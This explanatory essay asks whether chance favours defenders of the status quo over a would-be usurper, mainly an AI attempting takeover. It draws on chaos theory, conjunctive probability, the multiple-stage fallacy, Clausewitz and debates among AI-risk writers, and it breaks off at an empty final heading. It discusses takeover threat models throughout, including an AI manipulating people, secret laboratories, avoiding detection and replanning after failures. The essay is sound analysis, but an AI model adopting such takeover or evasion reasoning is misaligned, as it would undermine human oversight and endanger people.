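# Does noise favor defenders of the status quo over would-be usurpers?

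## The argument and where it comes from

Debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often concern whether an AI system, or many systems acting together, could seize control from the people and institutions that now hold it. One argument against a sudden takeover is that chance can spoil any of the many steps in a takeover plan, while those in power need only keep existing structures running. If that is right, unpredictability on balance favors incumbents, and even a very capable AI would face some of the same risks as a general plotting a coup. The argument is informal and draws on computer science, chaos theory and military thought.

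A contest for the chair of a tennis club illustrates the basic terms. A member who wants to replace the chair must collect signatures from a fifth of the members, get the secretary to call a special meeting, bring half the membership to it and win the vote. The chair doesn't have to do anything. It snows on the night of the meeting, too few members come, the meeting lapses and the chair stays. The member is the *challenger*, or usurper, an actor trying to take control from those who hold it. The chair is the *defender*, who holds control now and wins if it doesn't change hands. The *status quo* is the present distribution of control and the institutions that uphold it, here the chair's position and the club's rules. The snow is *noise*, meaning variation in outcomes that an actor can neither predict nor remove, however skilled. If a challenger forgot to check a reliable forecast, her trouble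 would be carelessness rather than noise, because a better planner would have avoided it.

Noise can also hurt the chair. If frost bursts the pipes of a clubhouse he neglected to insure, angry members may fill the hall. Writers often conflate two claims about noise. The *limit claim* is that noise limits what any actor, on either side of a contest, can foresee and plan. The *asymmetry claim* is that noise hurts the challenger more than the defender. The limit claim does not imply the asymmetry claim, because chance that affects both sides equally brings their odds of winning closer to even. This helps the weaker side, which may well be the challenger.

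### Unpredictability at the limit of skill

An actor of unlimited intelligence might seem to face no noise at all, since it could work out in advance where the snow will fall. Chaos is the main reason to think otherwise. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If an observer measures the starting state with error ε₀, and errors grow at rate λ, the error after time t is roughly ε₀e^(λt). A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the size of the system's ordinary variation, E, and that happens at

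T = (1/λ) ln(E/ε₀).

Better instruments and models shrink ε₀, but because ε₀ is inside the logarithm, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study of an early atmospheric model, in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, extending a forecast by fifty days requires a starting state about a thousand times as precise, and extending it by a hundred days requires one about a million times as precise.

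*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, applies the argument to AI. It defines a superintelligence as a mind with arbitrarily large computing power and memory that still obeys the laws of physics. Such a mind would have instruments of finite precision and theories with small errors, and thermal and quantum effects would add further uncertainty. Once those errors have grown to a visible size, no amount of thought can recover the lost information.

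*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a companion page from AI Impacts by the same two authors, compares three games. Almost everyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. In chess, the best machine has been ahead of the best human since 1997. In pinball, neither a human nor a machine can plan a shot that depends on where the ball will be after more than a few bounces, because uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with each bounce. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by about 240 million, enough to turn an error the width of an atom into one of a couple of centimeters.

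AI Impacts' boldest application of the argument is to people. Chaos in neurons typically amplifies errors within a second, so where a brain behaves chaotically, even a perfect copy would soon stop tracking the original, and an AI could not manipulate someone by rehearsing the conversation on a simulation. This is weaker than it sounds, because AI Impacts concedes that some human behavior is plainly predictable and that the statistics of a chaotic process can be predictable even when its details are not. For example, a swindler who writes to ten thousand people does not need to know which of them will pay.

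It is also unclear where the ceilings are. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and searched for the starting conditions that would have made its 2020 forecasts most accurate. With those conditions, the error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond thirty days. But the search relied on knowing the weather that followed, and whether anyone can find such starting conditions in real time is an open question. When the researchers fed the same conditions to a different model, the improvement was 21% at best, so much of the original gain probably came from offsetting GraphCast's own mistakes. Still, the two-week limit looks less secure than it did, so the argument is weak if it needs a ceiling at a particular height, and the logarithm is its better-supported part.

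*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) presents a more formal version of the claim that prediction has limits. It combines chaos with incompleteness, the result in logic that any sufficiently strong and consistent formal system leaves some truths unprovable. It concludes that, in general, no agent that reasons by computation and predicts with finite precision can determine how far ahead it can predict, and that greater scale does not remove this limit. The same would apply to a government trying to foresee a coup.

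### Returns to intelligence at long horizons

A limit on how accurately anyone can predict matters for a takeover if it narrows the gap between the AI and its opponents. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), argue that it does. They distinguish short-term goals, whose products people can judge on their merits (a won chess game, a bridge design, a piece of software), from long-term goals such as raising a country's output over a generation, where nobody can judge a strategy with confidence until it has played out. Over short periods, sophisticated prediction beats simple rules by a wide margin. As the horizon lengthens, the accuracy of every method falls toward that of some simple baseline, and extra sophistication helps less and less. Their first example is weather, where heavy numerical simulation is worthwhile for forecasts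 of days to weeks but its advantage fades beyond that.

Their second piece of evidence is scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who ran companies with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, members of parliament about 0.7 and mayors about 0.6. Doctors had scored about 1.2 and economists about 1, yet the heads of the large companies earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if the ability to process information were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top tenth of a percent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

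The Swedish figures are weaker evidence than the weather. AI Impacts points out that good rules of thumb for a chaotic setting are themselves hard to find, so the skill needed for the best possible performance need not fall as the horizon lengthens, even though each further bit of intelligence helps less. And if companies trade intelligence off against charisma when they choose a chief executive, the same averages would appear even if intelligence helped at every level. A sample of Swedish men also provides no evidence about minds far outside the human range.

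After discussing diminishing returns, Barak and Edelman consider a contest between an AI with long-term goals and humans who have short-term AI to write their code, secure their networks and analyze their options. They grant that a powerful AI with long-term goals may one day exist, but they doubt that only such AIs will be powerful. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run and staffed entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, if any, because the only thing it has that its rival lacks is deep strategy, which chaos makes less valuable. Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* makes a similar argument using chess, where a person loses to the best software but gets a much fairer fight if she has strong software of her own.

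The chess comparison creates a problem for those who use it. Barak and Edelman themselves note that teams of a human and an engine beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s, but that major tournaments of this kind seem to have stopped, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a similar result in business. Language models, 346 managers and three trained investors predicted which of thirty live Kickstarter campaigns would raise the most money. The human rankings correlated with the outcome at between 0.04 and 0.45. The best model reached 0.74, and no combination of humans and AI beat it. A crowdfunding campaign lasts weeks, which is short-term by Barak and Edelman's standard, so the result does not refute their view of long horizons, but it does count against the assumption that a human at the top adds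 something.

The best AI systems now predict world events about as well as the best human forecasters, but they haven't clearly surpassed them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, although the human baseline dates from 2024. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. We would expect AI systems to level off near this point if humans were already close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, but we would also see a near-tie if the systems were still improving and had only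 just caught up, so we can't tell from these results which is true.

Heninger and Johnson, who supply most of the physics, disagree with Barak and Edelman's conclusion. They think humans with narrow AI are unlikely to be able to compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many tasks that are not chaotic, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic ones. They think the gap in skill is smaller than one might expect but still well above zero. Whoever is right, the dispute is about which side plans better. Neither of the two firms is an incumbent that wins by default, so the contest between them cannot support the asymmetry claim.

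### Friction and the strength of defense

An older body of thought treats incumbency as an advantage in itself. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, whose *On War* was published in 1832, after his death, used the word "friction" for the small mishaps that together make war in the field different from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote, in the translation given in Falltide's *Friction, or, Why AI Will Not Replace White-Collar Jobs*. He gives the example of a traveler who expects to arrive by evening but is delayed by a lack of fresh horses at the inn, then a bad road, then bad weather. Watts's *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, written long after Clausewitz, still treats friction as an inevitable impediment to effective action.

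Friction slows both armies, so on its own it is only a military version of the limit claim. Clausewitz argues for asymmetry in Book Six, where he calls defense the stronger form of war. Given equal means, he says, holding ground is easier than taking it, and the defender benefits whenever the attacker lets time pass unused through misjudgment, fear or sloth. He adds that a defender can usually hope for more outside help, because most states have an interest in the existing order. But defense can only preserve, so he thinks a side that grows strong enough should attack. Several of his other reasons for the defender's advantage, such as fortresses and a friendly population, would apply even in a war without friction.

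Adam Elkus brought friction into the debate about AI in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He criticizes takeover stories because only the humans in them face friction. The AI persuades, bribes and blackmails without difficulty, although it has no body and depends on people for every physical act. He compares it to Vladimir Putin, who planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine in near isolation, using reports that subordinates had shaped to please him. Dependence on unreliable helpers is a reason to expect more friction on the challenger's side. But in another of Elkus's examples, friction hampered established institutions, when American public health bodies could not get people to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Elkus grants that none of this refutes the takeover stories.

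### The asymmetry claim in four premises

None of these writers states the whole asymmetry claim. It has to be put together from several of them, and it needs four premises.

1. Takeover needs a long conjunctive plan, that is, a plan that succeeds only if every one of its steps succeeds. Barak and Edelman give some likely steps in a footnote: setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries, building laboratories without anyone noticing.

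2. Noise can break each step, and the break is not repaired. Heninger and Johnson supply the first half. They discuss a story in which an AI says something that slightly alters a person's tone of voice in the next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends in lethal nanofactories. Somewhere along such a chain, they answer, an event will depend on something chaotic. For the second half, the nearest thing is a remark by Barak and Edelman about training: a game-playing program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, and the real world allows no such reset.

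3. Existing structures keep running without comparable effort. This is Clausewitz's point about holding and taking, carried over from armies to governments, markets and companies.

4. A failed attempt costs the challenger its chance. People who write about AI risk call a failed early attempt a warning shot. It would alert the defenders, who would then watch more closely and perhaps shut the challenger down. Secret laboratories belong on Barak and Edelman's list for the same reason, since discovery could end the plan.

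Premises 1 and 2 make success unlikely because the chances of the separate steps multiply, but they do not yet favor either side. Governments also depend on long chains of steps, from collecting taxes to paying soldiers, and if noise broke those chains just as easily, both sides would suffer. Premise 3 states how the two sides differ. Premise 4 is needed because a challenger with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed by luck.

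All four premises are matters of degree, and each can fail separately. Premise 2 does not hold for a challenger that watches results and changes course, and an institution that one large shock can topple is an exception to premise 3. Premise 1 is easiest to defend when applied to the most fanciful plans. AI Impacts admits that most people's worry does not rest on the tone-of-voice story, and chance is much less likely to disrupt a plan made of a few robust steps.

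### Whether the argument proves too much

Critics object that arguments from chaos in general prove too much. These arguments hold that planning requires prediction and that chaotic systems, which are common, defy prediction, so no AI could carry out ambitious plans. The same reasoning applies equally well to humans, yet humans have built railways and landed on the moon. To save the argument, its supporter has to add that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, so that only chaos is left for a superintelligence to work with. That is very hard to show, because the claim would have to be consistent with the scientific progress that people still expect and rule out every way of avoiding a chaotic system or damping it down.

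Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* point out that people cope with the weather by finding ways to handle whatever comes, as well as by forecasting it. They add that listing things even a superintelligence cannot do doesn't settle how far it might surpass humans. AI Impacts accepts part of this, noting that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or make it irrelevant to their purpose.

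The reply succeeds against the limit claim when someone uses that claim to show that a superintelligence could not outplan people. It does not refute the asymmetry claim, which compares positions and would hold between two equally clever rivals. If a human takes the AI's place in the asymmetry claim, the conclusion is that human usurpers usually fail, and fail more often the longer their plans are. That conclusion is not absurd. It may be false, but the way to find out is to look at coups and conquests. The moon landing is not a counterexample, because NASA's engineers could test a rocket, watch it fail and build another with government money, and no incumbent was trying to exploit their mistakes.

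## Multiplying probabilities along a long plan

Premise 1 of the asymmetry claim is that a takeover needs a long plan in which every step must succeed. Such a plan looks bad for the challenger because the probabilities of the steps multiply, and the product can shrink fast. How fast depends on whether the outcomes of the steps are correlated.

Suppose a plan has n steps, all of them necessary, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went. Out of many attempts, a fraction p get past the first step. A fraction p of those get past the second, which leaves p × p of the original attempts, and so on to the end. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

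P = pⁿ.

With twenty steps at 95% each, the plan succeeds about 36% of the time. At 90% each, it succeeds about 12% of the time.

| Chance of success at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 0.001% |

Multiplying probabilities makes long plans look hopeless, but it also makes their odds very sensitive to small gains in reliability. When each step's chance of success, p, is close to 1, the plan's chance of success halves about every 0.69/(1 − p) steps, which is every 14 steps at 95% and every 69 at 99%. A challenger that cuts its per-step failure rate from 5% to 1% can therefore attempt a plan five times as long at the same overall risk.

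### Steps that succeed or fail together

The formula pⁿ holds only if the steps are independent, as coin tosses are, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. People often multiply probabilities without checking this, and Fallacy Files' *The Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2006) discusses a court case in which it happened. The steps of a plan are rarely independent. In the tennis club, a member popular enough to collect signatures from a fifth of the club can probably also fill the hall.

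The rule that always holds is the chain rule. If S₁ is success at the first step, S₂ success at the second and so on, and the vertical bar means "given", then

P(all n succeed) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁, S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the chance that the challenger passes a step, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. In that case, the world may be quite different from the one the forecaster first imagined.

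Suppose a challenger is equally likely to be a skilled one, who succeeds at 99% of steps, or a clumsy one, who succeeds at 80%, and an observer can't tell which. The average rate is 89.5%, and 0.895²⁰ is about 11%. But neither challenger has the average rate. The skilled one completes a twenty-step plan 82% of the time and the clumsy one about 1% of the time, so the right answer is

½ × 0.99²⁰ + ½ × 0.80²⁰ ≈ 41%.

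If all n steps of a plan share the same uncertain success rate p, calculating with the average rate always underestimates the plan's chance of success. This is because pⁿ curves upward as p rises, so a rate above the average raises that chance by more than a rate equally far below the average lowers it.

The same example shows why early success is evidence about later steps. The observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the challenger is skilled. Because clumsy challengers tend to drop out early, that probability rises to 74% after five successes and 89% after ten. A challenger who has completed ten steps has an 82% chance of completing the remaining ten, but an observer who kept using the average rate would estimate 33%. A defender who is reassured by how much a challenger still has left to do at the halfway point may therefore be badly mistaken.

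Dependence between steps can also hurt the challenger. A party that wins its first election may frighten its rivals into uniting, which makes the second election harder. If each of twenty steps has a 95% chance of success overall, the whole plan's chance can be anywhere from zero to 95%. It is 95% when all the failures fall in the same attempts, and zero when every attempt fails at exactly one step, with each step equally likely to be the one that fails. The steps' success rates alone therefore don't determine the plan's chance of success.

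### Chance and ignorance

A forecaster might put 95% on a step for two different reasons. The step might fail by chance one time in twenty, as when a car won't start on a cold morning. Or the forecaster might be only 95% sure that the step is possible at all. For example, they might be unsure whether physics allows a certain cheap weapon, so that either every competent builder will succeed or none will.

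Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's steps can give the same result whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance about whether the plan can work, but the two differ in what happens over repeated attempts. Suppose a plan has a 36% chance of success, and ten challengers try it one after another. If all the uncertainty is chance, and the attempts are independent, there is about a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. If it is all ignorance, that chance is still 36%, because they all succeed or all fail.

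In the asymmetry claim, "noise" means only chance failures. A product can also be low because the forecaster is ignorant, and that won't protect an incumbent if the forecaster turns out to be wrong. The 41% in the example above reflects both, because the observer doesn't know which challenger is at work, and the skilled one's remaining failures may well be noise. The distinction matters because most published estimates of the chance of an AI takeover multiply probabilities that reflect a lot of ignorance and little noise.

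### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known criticism of multiplying the probabilities of stages concerns a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, and (½)⁶ is about 1.6%. Morris (2016) recalls that Silver and his team compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, earlier candidates whose campaigns had failed.

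Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster breaks an event into stages, assigns a probability to each, and multiplies them to get a small number. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied that Trump's chance was then 25%, but prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put it at 74%.

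One of the three errors Yudkowsky identifies is multiplying absolute probabilities where the chain rule requires conditional ones. He suspects that Silver judged the late stages by imagining Trump as the weak candidate Silver thought he was, although a Trump who had reached those stages would have to be a strong one. He adds that knowing the rule isn't enough, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see it happen.

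Another error is to leave out alternative routes. If there are several ways to reach a stage, some of the listed steps aren't necessary. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.

The last is that people prefer moderate probabilities. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any step can't give a ten-step event more than 11%, however likely the event is. Someone who wants a low answer can also always list more steps. Yudkowsky points out that the market's 74% implied about 90% for one of the remaining stages and 80% for the other. Those figures would have sounded overconfident without the market.

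A small calculation shows how much of the trouble could come from the first error. Suppose Trump had the same chance p of success at each of the six stages, and that beforehand any value of p from 0 to 100% was equally likely. The average of p is 50%, as in Silver's forecast. But the average of p⁶ is 1/7, so his chance of the nomination is 14%. The average of p⁴ is 1/5, so once he has passed four stages, his chance of passing the other two is 1/7 divided by 1/5, or 71%. In his post-mortem, quoted in the MetaFilter post *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), Silver concluded that 2% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. The close match with both numbers is partly luck, since there was no special reason to treat all values as equally likely. Still, the example keeps Silver's average and adds only uncertainty about the true rate.

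A single election can't show that the method is bad, since an event with a 2% chance does sometimes happen. By March the markets also had months of polls to go on. The Advocate quotes Silver's admission that his early odds were "educated guesses" and did not come from a statistical model, as his site's odds usually did. That suggests he used the stages to present a hunch. Yudkowsky nevertheless recommends that nobody reason this way.

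Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, that is, that a person frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of the company storing his body are clearly related, so he had estimated the chance of bankruptcy in a world where society survived. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none worth counting. He put the chance of reviving the frozen body itself, without scanning the brain and running it on a computer, below 0.1%. He also did not think he was a motivated skeptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate had been high enough.

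Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine a surprise vividly enough, and that his first version had too many categories of "other" failures, which together came to 75%. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay shows how the first problem might still affect Kaufman. By his estimates, he had only about a 3% chance of being frozen and staying frozen properly. If that happened, one possible explanation is that cryonics had become large and successful, in which case people would also be more likely to develop the technology for revival. With about thirty events to estimate, tracing every connection of this kind is close to impossible.

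Kaufman's best evidence for the method is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy something. They estimate the share who click, the share of those who fill a basket and the share of those who pay, and multiplying these is usually more accurate than guessing the total directly. In a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page, quoted by a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its top forecasters used this approach all the time. The funnel works well because a shop measures its last rate on people who filled a basket, so that rate is already conditional on the earlier steps. The later steps of an AI takeover can't be measured this way, because nobody has a sample of AI systems that completed the first half.

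The same habits can push an estimate the other way. A disjunctive argument lists several ways something could happen, any one of which is enough. If twenty independent routes to a takeover each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Someone reluctant to put 0.1% on a far-fetched route will again choose a moderate figure, but here each added route raises the total. Routes can also share a cause of failure. If the same alert defender would block all twenty, they tend to fail together, and the true chance is lower than 64%. People seldom do this calculation. They just say that the case for danger "is disjunctive", which leaves the overestimate implicit and harder to check.

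### A five-stage estimate of AI risk

A recent dispute about AI risk turns on these points. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the book originated, wrote a long rebuttal. The review names five things that could prevent catastrophe and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

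- People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- If it doesn't, researchers find better methods in time (70%).
- If they don't, an AI is caught in a near miss and people shut the technology down (60%).
- If that fails too, the AI still can't defeat humanity (20%).

Catastrophe needs all five to fail, and 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 is about 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog calls even this figure insanely high for a risk of that kind. He says he avoided the multiple-stage fallacy by conditioning each stage on the ones before. He also thinks Silver's case was different, because once Trump had passed three stages he was very likely to pass the rest, while a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, might still be unable to kill everyone.

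Harms answers that saying "conditional on" doesn't make a number conditional. The review's reasons for optimism about better methods include training the AI's drives by reinforcement learning (rewarding good behavior), but that stage already assumes that such training didn't work. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, Harms would merge the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success, which is what the two 70% figures imply together.

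Harms also objects to taking an "outside view" of each stage, which means choosing a moderate number because the question is controversial. To show what can go wrong, he applies the method to survival instead. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 puts 99% on surviving it. Giving every year the same uninformed 99% yields a 37% chance of surviving the century, and so a 63% chance that everyone dies.

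Harms also objects that the review's arithmetic applies to the defenders. For a near miss to save us, an AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, all five succeed only about a third of the time, yet the review gives the whole stage a 60% chance. This also matters for the asymmetry claim, because unless doing nothing is enough, defenders also need a plan whose steps must all succeed.

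Harms also thinks the review leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity, or humans gradually losing their influence to AI without any attack. Bentham's Bulldog partly covers the first by assigning misuse a separate 8%. Harms would replace the five stages with two, which are that we might not build superintelligence, and that if we do, it might turn out fine. With the review's numbers, the chance of catastrophe if someone builds it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.9%, and multiplying by the 0.9 chance that someone does gives the same 2.6% as before. But Bentham's Bulldog would then have to defend 2.9% as a single estimate, and Harms thinks anyone below 5% on that question is overconfident or uninformed.

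Harms is right about the double counting, at least for reinforcement learning. If we cut both 70% figures to 50% and the 60% to 40%, the probability of catastrophe rises to about 11%, four times as high as before but still far from the near-certainty in the book. Near-certainty requires an argument that the safeguards are almost sure to fail, and pointing out a fallacy doesn't show that. Bentham's Bulldog's general defense also seems sound. People who forget to multiply make mistakes too, and a forecast that depends on several doubtful stages should usually be less confident than a forecast about any one of them.

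The review's final stage is the most relevant to noise because it alone concerns whether a misaligned superintelligence that had got that far could win. Bentham's Bulldog gives it an 80% chance. Most of the other stages concern what people will build, how training works and what researchers will discover. The uncertainty in those stages comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance, though a near miss could well involve bad luck for the AI. His low total therefore owes little to any belief that takeover plans fail by chance.

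### Steps that nobody has tested

*The bullseye framework*, an essay by the blogger and computational physicist titotal, argues that developers will probably build an AI that doesn't want to kill or enslave everyone well before they build one that could. It gives as one reason that conquering humanity takes several very different and very hard steps. One of Yudkowsky's scenarios, for example, needs four or five, including inventing nanofactories, microscopic machines that could build other things.

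titotal's argument that such steps would fail draws on titotal's own field. Solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, exactly for even a few atoms can take more memory than there are atoms in the universe. Physicists use approximations that need much less computation and are often good, but an approximation may not be good enough for a new purpose, and they have to run the experiment to find out. Other problems can't be solved reliably because the necessary information is missing, such as guessing a stranger's password on the first try from a log of their chats. *The bullseye framework* argues that every plan for world domination will contain steps of this kind. An AI that must experiment needs more time, can have bad luck and might be noticed.

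titotal adds that all people have flaws and all complex software has bugs. Developers find and remove the ones that affect an AI's ordinary work, but they leave others alone, and conquering the planet isn't ordinary work. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories, which did no harm to his chess.

In the LessWrong thread on the essay, one commenter objected that hardly anyone who fears AI imagines a plan that works the first time without experiments or corrections. Another replied that Yudkowsky had assumed such a plan when he predicted that everyone would die "shortly" after someone built a too-powerful AI, and a third answered that he had since said his view doesn't need that assumption. Whoever is right about Yudkowsky, the objection weakens titotal's case considerably, because a new step is much less dangerous to a challenger that can test it first than to one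 that must get it right at once. The first commenter also asked what we would gain from a few extra months of experiments when nobody was doing the monitoring that might detect them.

Commenters also denied that exact solutions matter. Nobody could arrange a city's atoms in the exact pattern that a nuclear explosion would leave, but someone who wants to destroy the city doesn't need that pattern. Similarly, a chess program can beat a person even if no computer in the universe could play perfect chess. These replies rebut the claim that hard computation makes takeover impossible, but they don't show that rough solutions would be good enough at every step. Building a nanofactory probably requires much more precision than destroying a city.

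Most of the flaws titotal describes are shortages of skill rather than noise, and a more capable AI would have fewer of them. The steps would also be far from independent. An AI that models proteins well enough to pass one laboratory step is more likely to pass the next, and a serious flaw in its judgment could ruin several steps at once. For a given average success rate, both facts make complete success more likely than pⁿ implies. Replying to another critic, titotal agreed that the essay was aimed mainly at the view that doom is imminent and certain, and that the longer term was much harder to predict. titotal said Einstein would lose a cage match with a gorilla because the side with overwhelming resources usually wins a short contest. That argument is about strength, and it would hold even if nothing ever went wrong by chance.

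### How many steps a plan has

All of these arguments depend on someone's count of the steps, and the count is partly arbitrary. A single step with a 90% chance of success is equivalent to two independent steps at about 95% each, or ten at about 99%. If the forecaster splits one step into ten but keeps each at 90% instead of raising the probabilities to match, the product falls to about 35%, even though the plan hasn't changed.

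Engineers who study how long machines last avoid the problem by using a hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far. If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the chance of getting to time T without a failure is

P = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

At a constant hazard of 1% a day, a hundred-day plan survives about 37% of the time, whether a planner describes it as three steps or three hundred. The hazard rate has to come from outside the formula, and nobody has measured it for takeovers. A supporter of premise 1 has to show that the total risk of a plan-ending failure is large, and a long list of steps is at best indirect evidence of that.

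The list may also include steps the plan doesn't need. In Barak and Edelman's example, the challenger sets up many companies to raise money, but most of them could go bankrupt if a few did well. The example also includes political campaigns in several countries, which not every takeover needs. Harms similarly suggests that an AI that couldn't build any exotic weapons might manage with robots carrying guns. That would still require a great many robots, so avoiding a step that takes ingenuity can mean adding one that takes a lot of work.

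Some steps are necessary only because the defender's rules require them. If the challenger in the tennis club changes the locks and announces that she is the new chair, she skips the signatures, the meeting and the vote, although she then needs the other members to accept this. A step can also become unnecessary when the challenger follows the rules. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won so many delegates beforehand that no fight took place.

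However a challenger carries out the plan, they must gain enough power to overcome resistance and avoid being stopped before then. Most skeptics list many more conditions, but each of these two could involve a great deal of risk. A mishap belongs in the multiplication only if it ends the plan, which depends on what the challenger can do next.

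## Replanning: correcting errors while a plan runs

Premise 2 of the asymmetry claim is that noise can break each step of a takeover plan and nothing repairs the break. The rule pⁿ assumes this, because it gives every step one try and ends the plan at the first failure. People rarely carry out plans that way. A driver who misses a turn takes the next one, and the challenger in the tennis club, whose meeting lapsed because of snow, can ask for another in the spring. Observing the result of a step and using it to choose the next one is called *replanning*.

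### Fixed plans and plans with feedback

Engineers speak of *open-loop control* when a controller follows a sequence of actions that it settled in advance, and of *closed-loop control* when it chooses each action after observing the current situation. In an open loop, the action u(t) depends only on the time t. In a closed loop,

u(t) = π(x(t), t),

where x(t) is the state of the system at time t and π is a rule that gives an action for every state the system might be in.

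The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot crossing a grid to reach a goal. In still air, the robot takes the same path under both kinds of control. When wind pushes it upward, a robot following a fixed sequence of moves continues the sequence and misses the goal. Under the closed-loop rule, the robot chooses each move based on the square it is in, so it still reaches the goal.

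People also need feedback to stay on course. *Walking straight into circles* (2009) used GPS to track volunteers who tried to walk straight for several hours through a large forest or the Sahara. When they could see the sun, they sometimes veered but never went in circles. When they couldn't, they circled repeatedly and, according to CORDIS's *Lost you will walk in circles*, didn't realize it. Blindfolded volunteers often walked in circles less than 20 meters across, but rarely in a consistent direction, which counts against explanations such as one leg being stronger. The researchers concluded that small random errors in the walkers' sense of direction build up without an outside reference to correct them.

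Regular correction can keep errors from accumulating, even when their causes remain unpredictable. Suppose currents push a boat about a kilometer sideways each hour, left or right at random. If the captain never checks the boat's position, the pushes partly cancel, but the typical error still grows with the square root of time and reaches about 10 kilometers after 100 hours. If the captain checks every hour and removes half the error, the typical error levels off at about 1.2 kilometers, however long the voyage lasts.

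In a chaotic system errors multiply instead of adding up, which makes correction harder but doesn't rule it out. The limit T on useful forecasts applies to a forecast from a single observation. An actor who can observe again and act before T has passed gets a new forecast each time. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, describes a classic result, the data-rate theorem, about how much information such an actor needs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, prove a version of it for imperfect sensors. If the error in direction i is multiplied by λᵢ at each step, then keeping the system within bounds requires observations that supply at least

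R = Σ log₂|λᵢ|

bits per step, where the sum covers the directions in which errors don't shrink. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

The theorem covers linear systems, which pinball isn't, but the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for pinball. Uncertainty about the ball grows about fivefold with each bounce, so a player who could nudge the ball between bounces would need about 2.3 bits of information per bounce, or 28 bits over twelve bounces. Predicting all twelve bounces in advance would take the same 28 bits, but in one measurement at the start, accurate to about one part in 240 million. Feedback lets the player collect the information a little at a time, as it becomes easy to measure.

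Kawan shows that some goals in chaotic systems need even less information. If the aim is only to keep the system inside a region, the controller can ignore instability that moves the system around within the region without pushing it out. But all of this assumes that the controller keeps observing the system and has enough power to act on what it sees. As one commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay put it, an actor that loses its connection to a chaotic system can expect the system to stop doing what the actor wanted.

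### Planning ahead and starting again

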